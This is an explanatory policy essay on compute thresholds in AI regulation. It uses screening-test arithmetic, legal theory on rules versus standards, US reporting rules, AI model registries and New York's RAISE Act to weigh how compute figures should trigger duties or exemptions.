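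Data from bowel cancer screening show what happens when the first cut-off moves. The first stage measures blood in a stool sample, and anyone above the cut-off should have a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. In *Variation in diagnostic performance of fecal immunochemical test (FIT) by cutoffs*, Ola, Seum and colleagues (2026) applied the cut-offs of 30 countries to 7,398 people in Germany, all of whom had a colonoscopy whatever their stool test showed. The lowest cut-off, from Flanders, would find 98% of cancers and require 17,598 colonoscopies per 100,000 people screened. The highest, from England, Wales and Northern Ireland, would find 56% and require 2,636. Only 54 participants had cancer, so the percentages are rough.

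Each further reduction in the cut-off finds fewer extra cancers per extra colonoscopy. A middle cut-off that Denmark, Italy and several other countries use finds 89% of cancers with about 8,800 colonoscopies. Moving from the highest cut-off to this one takes roughly 26 extra colonoscopies for each extra cancer found. Moving from this one to the lowest takes about 135, ignoring the precancerous growths that doctors also find. Lowering a compute threshold would probably bring similarly diminishing returns, since smaller models are more numerous and, on average, less capable.

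Ola and colleagues attribute the differences between countries largely to how many colonoscopies their health systems can carry out. AI regulators also have limited capacity. A low threshold is useful only if someone can do the 60 reviews. If the regulator has staff for 15, the other 45 models wait, and under a pure filter the heavy duties don't apply to them in the meantime.

### How costs move the best level

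The worked example can show how much lower the filter should be. If the threshold alone decides which models face duties, lowering it from the high level to the low one catches 4 models that would otherwise be missed, but imposes needless duties on 41 more harmless ones. Lowering it is worthwhile if missing a model is more than about 10 times as harmful as imposing duties on a harmless one.

If a review follows the threshold, and each review counts as a tenth of the burden of a needless set of duties, lowering the threshold avoids 3.6 missed models but adds 45 reviews and about 2 needless sets of duties. The added burden equals 6.6 needless sets of duties, so the lower threshold is better once a missed model is about 1.8 times as bad as a needless set of duties. A legislator who thinks a missed model is five times as bad should therefore choose the high threshold for a determinant and the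 low one for a filter.

Expensive reviews reverse this. If a review costs as much as a needless set of duties, the low filter is better only when a missed model causes a loss of more than 13 units. The rule that a filter belongs below a determinant depends on reviews being fairly cheap compared with the duties they can spare a developer.

Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the general formulas, which build on work by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer in the 1970s. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, judged before any review. Let L be the cost of needless duties, B the harm that duties would prevent if the model is dangerous, and K the cost of a review. If no review is available, the law should impose duties when

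p > L / (L + B)

If a review with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp is available, it is worth doing when

p > [(1 − Sp) × L + K] / [(1 − Sp) × L + Se × B]

There is also an upper limit, above which the law should impose duties without letting a review decide:

p > [Sp × L − K] / [Sp × L + (1 − Se) × B]

The table applies these formulas to the review from the worked example. The costs are invented too.

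| Costs | Impose duties, if no review exists | Send to review | Impose duties whatever a review would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1, B = 9, K = 0.1 | above 10% | above 1.8% | above 46% |
| Dearer review: K = 0.5 | above 10% | above 6.7% | above 24% |
| Dearer duties: L = 3 | above 25% | above 3.0% | above 73% |
| Worse harm: B = 99 | above 1% | above 0.17% | above 7.8% |

As review becomes more expensive, the range in which it makes sense narrows, and at a cost of about 0.77 the range disappears. Heavier duties raise all three limits, and worse harm lowers them. To turn these percentages into a number of operations, a legislator would need to know how the probability of danger rises with compute. Nobody knows that, so the formulas can show which way to move a threshold but can't confirm 10^25 or 10^26.

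If a missed model does as much harm as the last row assumes, the law does better to impose duties on all 60 models above the low threshold than to let a review exempt some of them. In the worked example, 15% of those models are dangerous, which is well above that row's upper limit. The review would spare about 48 harmless models, but it would also release 0.9 dangerous ones, and releasing those matters more once the harm from a missed model is over 47 times the burden of a needless set of duties. In such a case, a review can still be useful for adding duties, but it shouldn't have the power to remove them.

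Tuberculosis treatment shows how far apart the limits can be. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) estimates them from the choices that clinicians in South Africa made about hypothetical patients with HIV. For a stable hospital patient who might have tuberculosis outside the brain, the choices implied that clinicians would order a test above a probability of 8.2% and, if no test existed, would treat above 79.6%. For an unstable patient, who could die if treatment came late, the limits were 0.08% for testing and 3.4% for treatment.

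The review by de Rooij and colleagues also found that doctors don't follow the formulas very closely. Calculations suggest treating one common form of tuberculosis when its probability reaches about 2 to 3%, but most doctors say they would wait for 20 to 50%. One possible reason is that they feel worse about harming a patient through treatment than about leaving a disease to cause harm. Legislators may lean the same way, since developers given needless duties will complain at once, while people harmed by a model that screening missed can complain only afterwards.

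### Duties that cannot wait for a review

The formulas treat the review as available when the decision has to be made, but for AI models it often isn't. Evaluators have no finished model to test until training ends, and training takes about 84 days in the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter model.

Some duties are useless if they start after that, such as the precautions against theft mentioned earlier and any rule about how a developer may train a model. For these duties, the filter is in effect the deciding test. With the low threshold in the worked example, all 51 developers of harmless models (assuming one model each) would have to secure their training runs, and a review could release them from that duty only afterwards.

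A forecast could replace the missing review. The Commission lets a developer that disputes its model's status submit predicted benchmark results, for example from an analysis of how smaller models improved with scale. Heim and Koessler think such forecasts are probably still very unreliable, and note that forecasters disagree widely. To use invented numbers again, if forecasts were right about 60% of the dangerous models above the low threshold and 80% of the harmless ones, about 41 of the 51 harmless models would be spared the early duties, but 3.6 of the 9 dangerous models would go through training without them. Because the early duties are a small burden, sparing the harmless models isn't worth missing that many dangerous ones.

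Evaluators can also test a partly trained model. If it already shows a dangerous ability, the regulator learns of it early. If it doesn't, the result is only weak evidence about the finished model, which will have had more training and then enhancements after pre-training.

A screening result can become outdated after a model is released. *Beyond Training* describes how connecting a model of modest ability to tools and giving it lasting memory can turn it into a powerful agent, without necessarily adding to its training compute. If a rule requires a new review only when further training pushes total compute past a set figure, the old result would remain in place, even if evaluators had tested the model without those tools. Periodic re-testing would catch some of these changes, but only in models the regulator already knows about.

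## When is a fixed number better than case-by-case judgement?

The screening arithmetic covers only errors, but a law also costs money. Legislators have to work out what it should require, officials have to apply it to each model, and developers pay lawyers to tell them what the law requires of them. Legal scholars compared these costs, under the heading of "rules and standards", long before anyone regulated AI.

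Lawmakers fix a rule's content in advance, whereas a standard states an aim and leaves someone to work out what it requires once there is a case to judge. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) gives the example of a police officer. If the officer may ticket anyone who drives faster than 55 miles per hour, and nobody else, she only has to measure speeds. If her instructions are to "ensure safe driving", she has to decide what counts as safe. For AI, "evaluate every model trained with more than 10^26 operations" is a rule, and "evaluate every model that could cause a catastrophe" is a standard.

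### Timing and detail

*An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) treats the choice as a question of how precise a law should be, since precision costs money to produce and saves money later. Other writers listed the advantages and drawbacks of rules and standards. *Rules and Standards* (Schlag, 1985) doubts that such lists settle much. Compute thresholds give that doubt some support, because the predictability that helps an honest developer plan ahead also helps a less honest one plan to finish just below the threshold.

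*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, which get their content before people act, from standards, which get it afterwards. Kaplow argues that a law's level of detail is a separate matter, and he keeps the two apart again in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). Together, the two distinctions give four kinds of compute law: simple rules, detailed rules, simple standards and detailed standards.

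| | Little detail | Much detail |
|---|---|---|
| Content fixed in advance (rule) | Every model above 10^26 operations is covered | The line is 10^26, but 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, with another figure for fine-tuning |
| Content decided case by case (standard) | The regulator covers whichever models it judges most capable | The regulator weighs capability, safeguards, number of users and whatever else seems relevant |

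Policymakers have already tried more detailed thresholds. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as new if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

Many complaints about compute thresholds, such as that they ignore data quality or what the model is for, are complaints about too little detail. A longer rule could include those factors and still fix everything in advance, but it couldn't include a factor that nobody has thought of yet.

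### Why every rule misfires somewhere

Schauer describes a rule as a generalisation about a class of cases. A minimum driving age of sixteen rests on the generalisation that younger people drive less responsibly, which is known to be wrong about some careful fifteen-year-olds and some reckless adults. Even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly can work badly in circumstances that lawmakers could not have imagined. Those who chose a training-compute threshold when most gains came from bigger training runs had little reason to plan for models that improve by reasoning longer over each answer.

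On this account, a generalisation is a rule only if it is what Schauer calls "entrenched", meaning that officials follow it even when the result doesn't serve its purpose. If they set the number aside whenever they disagree with it, they are using a rule of thumb. Better drafting can reduce the number of misclassified models, but if officials corrected every remaining error, the threshold would no longer be a rule.

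Extending a rule may also require more legal authority than making an exception to it. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. Admitting a well-behaved guide dog corrects the rule where it covers too much, and keeping out bears and pigs corrects it where it covers too little. Keeping out bears and pigs seems to assert more authority, because it extends the prohibition to animals the sign doesn't mention. Schauer cautions that this impression depends on which mistakes by officials one thinks are worse. Still, it may help explain why a regulator can exempt a harmless model above a compute threshold with little controversy, but would want explicit statutory power before regulating a dangerous one below it.

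### The break-even number of cases

Kaplow argues that a rule usually costs more to write, because lawmakers have to investigate in advance, and less to apply. A standard is cheap to write, but somebody pays for an investigation each time a case comes up. A rule is therefore the cheaper choice when the number of cases exceeds

N* = (W_R − W_S) / (A_S − A_R)

where W_R and W_S are the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and A_R and A_S are the costs of applying them to one case. The formula assumes that the standard costs more per case. Application costs include what developers spend on finding out what the law requires of them, so a training run that a developer abandons on legal advice also counts as a case.

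Suppose a good rule costs $10 million in research and consultation, and a standard costs $1 million. Applying the rule to a model costs $0.05 million, and judging a model under the standard costs $0.65 million. With these invented figures, the break-even number is (10 − 1) / (0.65 − 0.05), or 15 cases.

| Number of cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10.25 million | $4.25 million |
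| 15 | $10.75 million | $10.75 million |
| 40 | $12 million | $27 million |

A rule costs less than a standard only if it covers more than 15 cases before it goes out of date. With five models a year, a rule that lasts ten years covers 50 cases and costs $12.5 million, compared with $33.5 million for the standard. If the rule is obsolete after two years, it covers only 10 cases and costs $10.5 million, compared with $7.5 million for the standard. A two-year rule needs at least eight models a year to cost less than the standard.

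A compute threshold may realistically last about two years before it is out of date. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.6 × 10^25 in two years. The research is a few years old, and if progress has sped up since, the threshold would go out of date sooner.

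Much then depends on how cheaply lawmakers can revise the rule. If they have to spend another $10 million every two years while the standard stays in force, each new version needs 17 cases to be worth it. If a revision costs $2 million, it needs only four. The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole statute. Being able to change the number cheaply is less useful if training compute has become the wrong thing to measure.

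Lawmakers could also avoid the cost of revision by leaving the old number in place, but errors would then add to the rule's cost. Suppose that an outdated number leads to misclassification 10 percentage points more often than case-by-case judgement would, and that each error costs $5 million. That adds $0.5 million to the rule's cost per case, and the number of cases needed to break even rises from 15 to 90. If the difference is 12 points or more, the rule costs more than case-by-case judgement however many cases there are. But the same calculation favours the rule if case-by-case judgement leads to more errors than the fixed number.

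### Few models, expensive mistakes

People usually argue for a standard in frontier AI because there are few models and the technology changes quickly. The first reason is weaker than the second. The projection mentioned earlier has 81 models exceeding 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. If even a fifth of them appeared within one two-year period, that would be 16 cases, just past the invented break-even point. At 10^25, the projection is about twice as high.

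A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that only two models had exceeded 10^23 operations in 2017, and that more than 200 had done so by the time the paper was written. This spreads the effort of making the rule over more models. But the count rises because large training runs have become ordinary, so crossing the threshold becomes weaker evidence that a model is unusual and may eventually stop being informative.

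A rule, on the other hand, lets developers know the law before they pay for a training run. At the optimistic chip prices quoted earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. Suppose that under a standard, the regulator has a 20% chance of forbidding the finished model's release, and that the developer would have skipped the run if it had known. Not knowing then costs $14 million per run on average, which is more than the entire extra cost of writing the rule, so the rule saves money overall from the first case.

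A compute threshold provides this much certainty only if it settles what the developer may do. If it is only a filter, the developer knows in advance that somebody will examine the model, but not what they will find. Schauer thinks arguments from certainty and predictability are often overstated, and pays more attention to how rules allocate power. The legislature decides which models are covered if the law sets a fixed number, while the regulator decides if the law sets a standard. If the regulator has little expertise, much of that power passes to the developer that supplies the evidence.

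A fixed number also suits a weak regulator, because checking a compute estimate is much easier than judging whether a model is dangerous. A developer knows its own costs better than the regulator does and can exaggerate them to argue for lighter duties, but a fixed number leaves nothing to negotiate. Two developers that use the same compute get the same treatment, however good their lawyers are. This is only partly fair, since one of their models may be far more dangerous than the other. A regulator that is too weak to judge models may also be unable to choose a sensible number.

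### A rule for who, a standard for what

Lawmakers can combine rules and standards in the same law. A compute filter uses a rule to decide which developers officials examine and a standard to decide what those developers must then do. Such mixtures are common. Schauer regards rules and case-by-case decisions as points on a continuum, and *Surveying the "Forms of Doctrine" on the Bright Line Balancing Test Continuum* describes several hybrids that judges use, including exceptions, escape hatches and lists of factors to weigh. In those terms, the EU's rebuttable presumption is a rule with an escape hatch, and a flag followed by a review is a rule followed by a factor test.

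In the previous section's screening example, a low threshold flagged 60 of 400 models. Applying the invented costs to that example shows the benefit of combining a fixed number with case-by-case review. Assume that writing the threshold and the review standard together costs $3 million, because a threshold used as a filter can be rougher than one that decides the outcome.

| Approach | Writing | Applying the number to 400 models | Judging models individually | Total |
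|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for every model | $1 million | none | $260 million (400 models) | $261 million |
| Number alone | $10 million | $20 million | none | $30 million |
| Filter, then standard | $3 million | $20 million | $39 million (60 models) | $62 million |

The filter costs less than a quarter as much as judging every model. It costs $32 million more than the number alone and spares about 48 harmless models from heavy duties, or roughly $0.66 million per model spared. If heavy duties cost a developer less than that, the number alone is better value. The comparison slightly favours the filter because it leaves out the 0.9 dangerous models that the review wrongly releases.

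*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests adding a compute threshold to texts whose scope is vague, such as the code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed on in October 2023 for organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems". That would turn a standard about who is covered into a rule. The article also describes using compute as one factor within a standard. For instance, the US Food and Drug Administration might treat a large change in training compute as one of many signs that the software in a medical device has changed enough to need another review.

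Several thresholds can partly replace case-by-case judgement. Under the proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, developers of lower-compute models would register and run benchmarks, while developers of higher-compute models would submit a safety plan and get a permit. The duties would increase in steps, and no official would have to decide which ones apply to a model. In Kaplow's terms, this is a more detailed rule. It treats higher-compute models differently from lower-compute ones but does not distinguish harmless higher-compute models from dangerous ones.

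### Starting with principles

A law that uses compute as a first filter still needs a standard for the models above the threshold. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) considers how specific such a standard should be. It contrasts a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a rule that requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they go out of date more easily and encourage box-ticking. The right balance can differ between requirements, so the paper looks separately at nine safety practices, including model evaluations, protection of model weights against theft, and monitoring for misuse.

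They advise starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers follow them, and urgently building up the regulators' abilities. The requirements should probably become more rule-like over time. But developers need to know in advance which models the law covers, which favours using a measurable test for coverage from the start.

They also treat compute as an initial filter. Three of them, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, wrote the 2024 paper on risk thresholds, so this isn't independent support for using compute that way.

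Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven assumptions and accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if these are wrong. They assume that the technology's risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are still new. They also assume that developers are best placed to improve those practices, but that their incentives don't match the public interest. Finally, they assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, that regulators are still better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

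The assumption about what regulators do best is plausible, because it is often easier to see that a security plan is bad than to design a good one. But spotting a bad plan still takes some skill. If a regulator lacks that skill, a vague principle leaves each developer to judge its own safety, and according to the paper, developers' incentives can't be trusted. A few crude, fixed duties would then be safer than an ambitious principle.

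The lower the threshold, the less safe it is to assume that developers can cope with uncertainty. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can employ lawyers to interpret "safe and secure", but a newcomer that just crosses 10^25 operations, for about $7 million in chip rental, may struggle to. As discussed in the previous section, a filter should usually sit lower than a deciding threshold, so it will tend to cover more of the firms that find open-ended duties hardest. Lawmakers who choose a low filter therefore have reason to make at least the early duties specific.

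### When nobody rebuts a presumption

One objection to mixed forms is that they turn into fixed rules in practice. If a law presumes that every model above the threshold is risky, and no developer ever proves otherwise, the presumption works like a fixed rule. Schauer (2005), in *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards*, calls the general drift of standards into rules "rulification".

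The drift can happen even if many of the covered models are harmless. A developer will object only if the expected savings exceed the cost of objecting. If the duties cost $5 million and an objection costs $1 million, objecting is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 20%. The first developer to object faces the worst odds because nobody yet knows what evidence will satisfy the regulator. Its competitors can also use whatever it learns without paying for it, so each developer may reasonably wait for another to go first.

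A lack of objections doesn't prove that this has happened. Perhaps every model above the threshold is risky, so no developer has good grounds to object. Schauer also argues that rules in the legal systems we know best generally have presumptive rather than conclusive force, so it is normal for a presumption to stand in most cases. But the lack of objections becomes stronger evidence as the threshold ages. Once unremarkable models routinely cross it, some of their developers should have good grounds to object. If none of them tries, the likelier explanation is that objecting costs too much or seems hopeless.

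Rulification can also be useful, depending on how it comes about. If a regulator accepts an objection because a model scores far below the leading ones on named tests, and publishes its reasons, the next developer can compare its own scores before spending anything. Several such decisions would form a second rule, more detailed than the compute figure and based on actual models. Schuett and colleagues hope for a similar development from principles to rules. If the presumption hardens into a rule only because nobody objects, the regulator learns nothing and the number stays as crude as when legislators chose it. To avoid this, the regulator could review a few unchallenged models on its own initiative and publish its findings.

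## What can a law ask for when compute only triggers notification or registration?

When a compute threshold triggers only a duty to notify, the government learns who is training which model, when, and how the developer protects it from theft, without anyone having to assess the risk first.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, compares such duties to the registration of cars, pesticides and companies. Governments can't easily tax, inspect or sue what they can't identify, and registration gives them what she calls "legibility". AI used to be fairly legible because it came inside products such as medical devices. But the most advanced general-purpose models come from private companies that keep their methods secret, so officials know little beyond what the companies choose to disclose. Hadfield would therefore set the threshold at the point where officials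 no longer know what developers are doing, which may differ from the point where models become dangerous.

On that view, the weak link between compute and risk matters much less. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to file some paperwork, and officials still learn something from it.

### What the developer reports

The US Commerce Department listed its questions for developers in a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives a longer list for a national registry. The table combines the main items from both.

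| Information | Who wanted it | What officials could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's identity and contact details | Registry proposal | Know whom to call, inspect or sue |
| Current and planned training | Commerce | Prepare before the model exists |
| Compute, parameters and training data | Registry proposal | Compare models, forecast abilities and see which other rules apply |
| Security of the model's weights (its parameters) | Both | Judge how easily someone could steal it |
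| Results of safety tests | Both | Prepare for particular threats, such as help with biological weapons |
| Monitoring after release | Registry proposal | Find out whether the developer would notice misuse |

Neither list includes the model itself, and neither requires a developer to run any particular test, so a developer that had run few tests would have little to report.

### The American attempt, 2023 to 2025

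Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In January 2024 the Commerce Department began a compulsory survey of companies it believed were developing such models, and in September it proposed a permanent reporting duty. The legal basis for the duty was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. The department therefore wanted to know whether military suppliers could rely on these models, as well as whether an enemy could misuse them.

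Under the proposal, a company would email the department every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The department would reply with questions on the topics in the table, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would then have 14 days to supply any missing information and seven days to clarify an answer. A company with nothing new to report would confirm this for seven quarters in a row and could then stop emailing. There would be a separate survey for biological models.

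Companies also had to report computing clusters above the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 of the H100 chips in the earlier example. At half its peak speed, a cluster that size performs 10^26 operations in about 23 days. If officials know where these clusters are, they also know who could carry out a reportable run, even if the owner reports none.

By the same arithmetic, a company that decided on April 20 to start such a run could have finished it well before its next notice fell due on July 15, and its detailed answers might not have arrived until August. Developers usually plan large runs months ahead, so this would have been unusual. The EU's two-week notice makes such a delay less likely.

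The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and that the survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Spread over 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two months of one person's work. At $200 an hour (an invented figure), the whole industry would pay $1 million a year, while chip rental for a single run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule, so nobody found out whether the estimate was right.

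### Even a short report needs a counting rule

A company can't know whether it has to report until it knows which computation to count. The order didn't mention fine-tuning, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* explains how a developer could use this omission to avoid reporting. Suppose the developer has a model somewhat below the threshold and wants a better one. Training a larger model from scratch would cross the threshold and require a report. If the developer instead trains the existing model much further, it can argue that the extra computation doesn't count, although the total may be just as large.

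Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They base this on a scaling law in which a model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. They treat a 2% fall in loss as the smallest improvement that researchers can reliably detect, and this takes

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, or 14.4% more, which they round up to 15%.

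The proposal would rarely change who has to report. A model that starts below about 8.7 × 10^25 operations needs more than 15% extra to reach 10^26, so the proposal and a simple running total give different results only for models that start between that figure and the threshold. Its main benefit is that developers could ignore small adjustments, which are very common. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama alone. Its weakness is that compute is a poor measure of how much some later training improves a model. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1% of the original compute.

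The Commerce Department's draft closed part of the gap by defining training as any process in which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning. But it defined a "training run" the same way and did not specify whether compute from successive processes should be added together. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning could have argued that it had conducted two runs, both below the threshold.

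The draft also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Otherwise, a developer could have counted both as one operation and reported a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations as 8 × 10^25.

When the duty is this light, a company that is unsure whether it applies can report anyway. But evasive companies won't, and officials have more reason to want to hear from them than from the careful companies that will.

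### From periodic reports to a registry

A registry adds a standing list and, usually, a consequence for models that are not on it. In July 2023, before the executive order, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that developers of models slightly beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced, should confidentially disclose their size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Deploying or using an unregistered model above the threshold would be illegal, so customers would ask for proof of registration, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work in the country.

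McKernon and colleagues worked out the details a year later. Developers would register a model before deployment, could group similar models into families, and would check their entries twice a year. The registry would not set safety standards or grant licences. A developer that failed to register would face a fine based on its turnover, but the main sanction would be losing customers. Hadfield co-wrote this proposal too, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so its agreement with the 2023 article isn't independent support.

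AI registries already existed, but for other purposes. China's 2021 rules require providers of certain algorithms to register, mainly to manage effects on public opinion. The EU's AI Act requires registration of systems used in sensitive areas such as education and law enforcement, in a registry that McKernon and colleagues describe as mostly a contact directory.

Both American registry proposals apply when a developer wants to deploy a model. A company could therefore train a very capable model and use it internally for a year without registering it. The Commerce Department's rule would have covered that model because it applied to training, even if the company never released the model. This difference has become more important as developers use their own models to do AI research. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wants the federal government to be able to see which models companies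 use internally and how far they have automated their research.

### What New York requires

Hadfield wrote in early 2026 that the United States had no registration regime specifically for AI. That changed on March 27, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

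Under the text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current "disclosure statement" on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The category combines the 10^26 threshold with a revenue test. The statement must give

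- the developer's name and every name it trades under;
- the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices;
- its main owners, which means holders of 5% or more for a private company (including former holders from the past five years) and of 50% or more for a public one;
- three contact people.

The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the reported facts change materially or the model changes hands. The developer also pays a share of the cost of administering the act. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed.

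New York's register covers companies. The statute does not list a compute figure, training date, security measure or test result among the statement's required contents, although the office may require more information. Crossing the threshold also brings duties well beyond registration, some of which give New York information about risk. Large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

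The penalty for not filing, or for not correcting false information, is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company the duty covers. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) links the registration deadline to fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act provides for those fines when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, among other violations. It is debatable whether an unfiled disclosure statement counts as such a document.

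### Is the burden really low?

The direct cost to large developers is small by the Commerce Department's estimate, and even more clearly so for New York's form. New York's levy might cost them more than the paperwork. If the office spent $5 million a year and divided the cost equally among five companies, each would pay $1 million a year. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue that can afford to train a model using more than 10^26 operations can afford that too.

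The indirect risks of registration deserve more attention. One is leaks, since a registry gathers several companies' secrets in one place. McKernon and colleagues list what a thief might find, such as the locations of data centres, the names of people with access to a model, and test results that show how to misuse it. They would give only approved officials access to the registry and let the public see only whether a model is registered. The Commerce Department promised confidentiality under the Defense Production Act, and New York exempts incident reports and risk summaries from its public-records law.

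Legal confidentiality stops officials from publishing a report, but it doesn't stop hackers or settle how many officials should have a copy. New York's office may pass reports to other government bodies, and Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sharing them with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. More officials could then act on a warning, but hackers would also have more accounts to target. The surest protection is to collect less, but that leaves regulators with less information. New York's disclosure statement holds little worth stealing because it contains almost no information about the models.

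Critics also fear that a light duty will grow into a heavy one. McKernon and colleagues reply that their registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and that new rules should follow only if evidence shows a need. Yet the same report lists licensing, compulsory outside evaluations and mandatory off-switches among the things a registry could make possible. The critics' prediction is reasonable, but it counts against a registry only if the later rules are bad, and officials with several years of reports would probably write better rules than officials without them. A legislature can limit the growth by requiring a new statute for each new duty. New York instead let the office consider further reporting requirements on its own authority. In September 2026, before the act had taken effect, Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler,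 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

The reports may also go unread. At most 15 companies would report four times a year, so the Commerce Department would receive at most 60 notices a year, which a small team could read closely. McKernon and colleagues hope that running a registry will train such a team, but admit that the money for it may be lacking. New York announced its office's first full-time employee less than four months before the RAISE Act was due to take effect. The state's attorney general then announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

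Officials also depend on developers to send the notices. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* states that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, which distributes code for the programming language Ruby. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the EU's reporting duty may be part of the reason. Incidents are harder to define than a number of operations, but the fine-tuning gap could have led to missed compute notices in the same way.

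### Does a notice reduce risk if nobody can act on it?

Reports prevent harm only if they change someone's decision. Suppose each company's reports have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of containing a warning of a preventable accident that would cost $1 billion. If officials always prevented the accident, the reports would be worth $1 million a year per company. At the invented hourly rate above, reporting costs each of 15 companies about $67,000 a year, so the duty is worth its cost only if officials would prevent the accident at least 7% of the time. They can't do that if they have no power to intervene and nobody else to warn.

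Officials usually have some power already. Hadfield and colleagues point out that a registry would help enforce existing export controls and restrictions on biological weapons. The Commerce Department expected to use test results to decide whether the country needed new defences, which requires no power over the developer. For example, if a government learns in spring that a model due in autumn may be good at finding software flaws, it can spend the summer repairing its own systems. Reporting may also change what developers do, since a company that has to describe its security to officials has a reason to improve it first. This effect is plausible, but neither the order nor the registry proposals include evidence of its size.

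Hadfield and colleagues also expect registration to separate scrupulous developers from the rest, because a company that avoids such an easy duty invites suspicion. This works only if someone notices the missing entry. Customer checks could reveal an unregistered model on the market, and cluster reports could point to a hidden training run. Without either, a regulator can't tell that an unregistered developer exists.

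ARI treats visibility as one part of a scheme that also needs minimum federal safety standards and independent checks that developers meet them. Hadfield would make the registry itself a means of enforcement. If buyers had to verify a model's registration, perhaps automatically each time their software called the model, suspending the registration could quickly halt the model's commercial use. Suspension would do little about a stolen copy, or about a model that its developer uses only internally unless the check covered that use.

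A registry that can suspend registrations is closer to a licensing system than its modest paperwork suggests, because a developer may sell its model only while the model is registered. Officials would need grounds for a suspension, and the compute figure that triggered registration doesn't provide any.

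## How can a developer above the threshold show that its model should be exempt?

A law can require the developer to show that its model is safe, even though a compute figure alone gives officials no grounds for treating that model as dangerous. The EU's AI Act does this through its rebuttable presumption for general-purpose models above 10^25 operations. Under early drafts of California's SB 1047, the developer's own signed statement was enough to exempt a model above the threshold from some or all of the duties.

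### Who has to prove what

A presumption requires a court or an official to accept one fact once somebody has established another. Many legal systems presume that a person is dead if nobody has heard from them for seven years. This presumption is rebuttable, so a recent letter in the missing person's handwriting can defeat it. A conclusive presumption allows no contrary evidence. English law treats every child under ten as incapable of committing a crime, and a prosecutor can't argue that a particular nine-year-old understood what he was doing. A conclusive presumption is in effect a fixed rule, and so is a compute threshold that allows no objection.

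Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two parts. Whoever bears the burden of production has to bring some evidence or lose at once. Whoever bears the burden of persuasion loses if the judge is still in doubt after hearing everything.

By default, a presumption in a US federal civil case shifts only the burden of production. If a compute law worked this way, a developer would only need to submit credible test results, and the regulator would then have to show that the model was dangerous. If the law also shifted the burden of persuasion, the developer would lose any case that remained in doubt.

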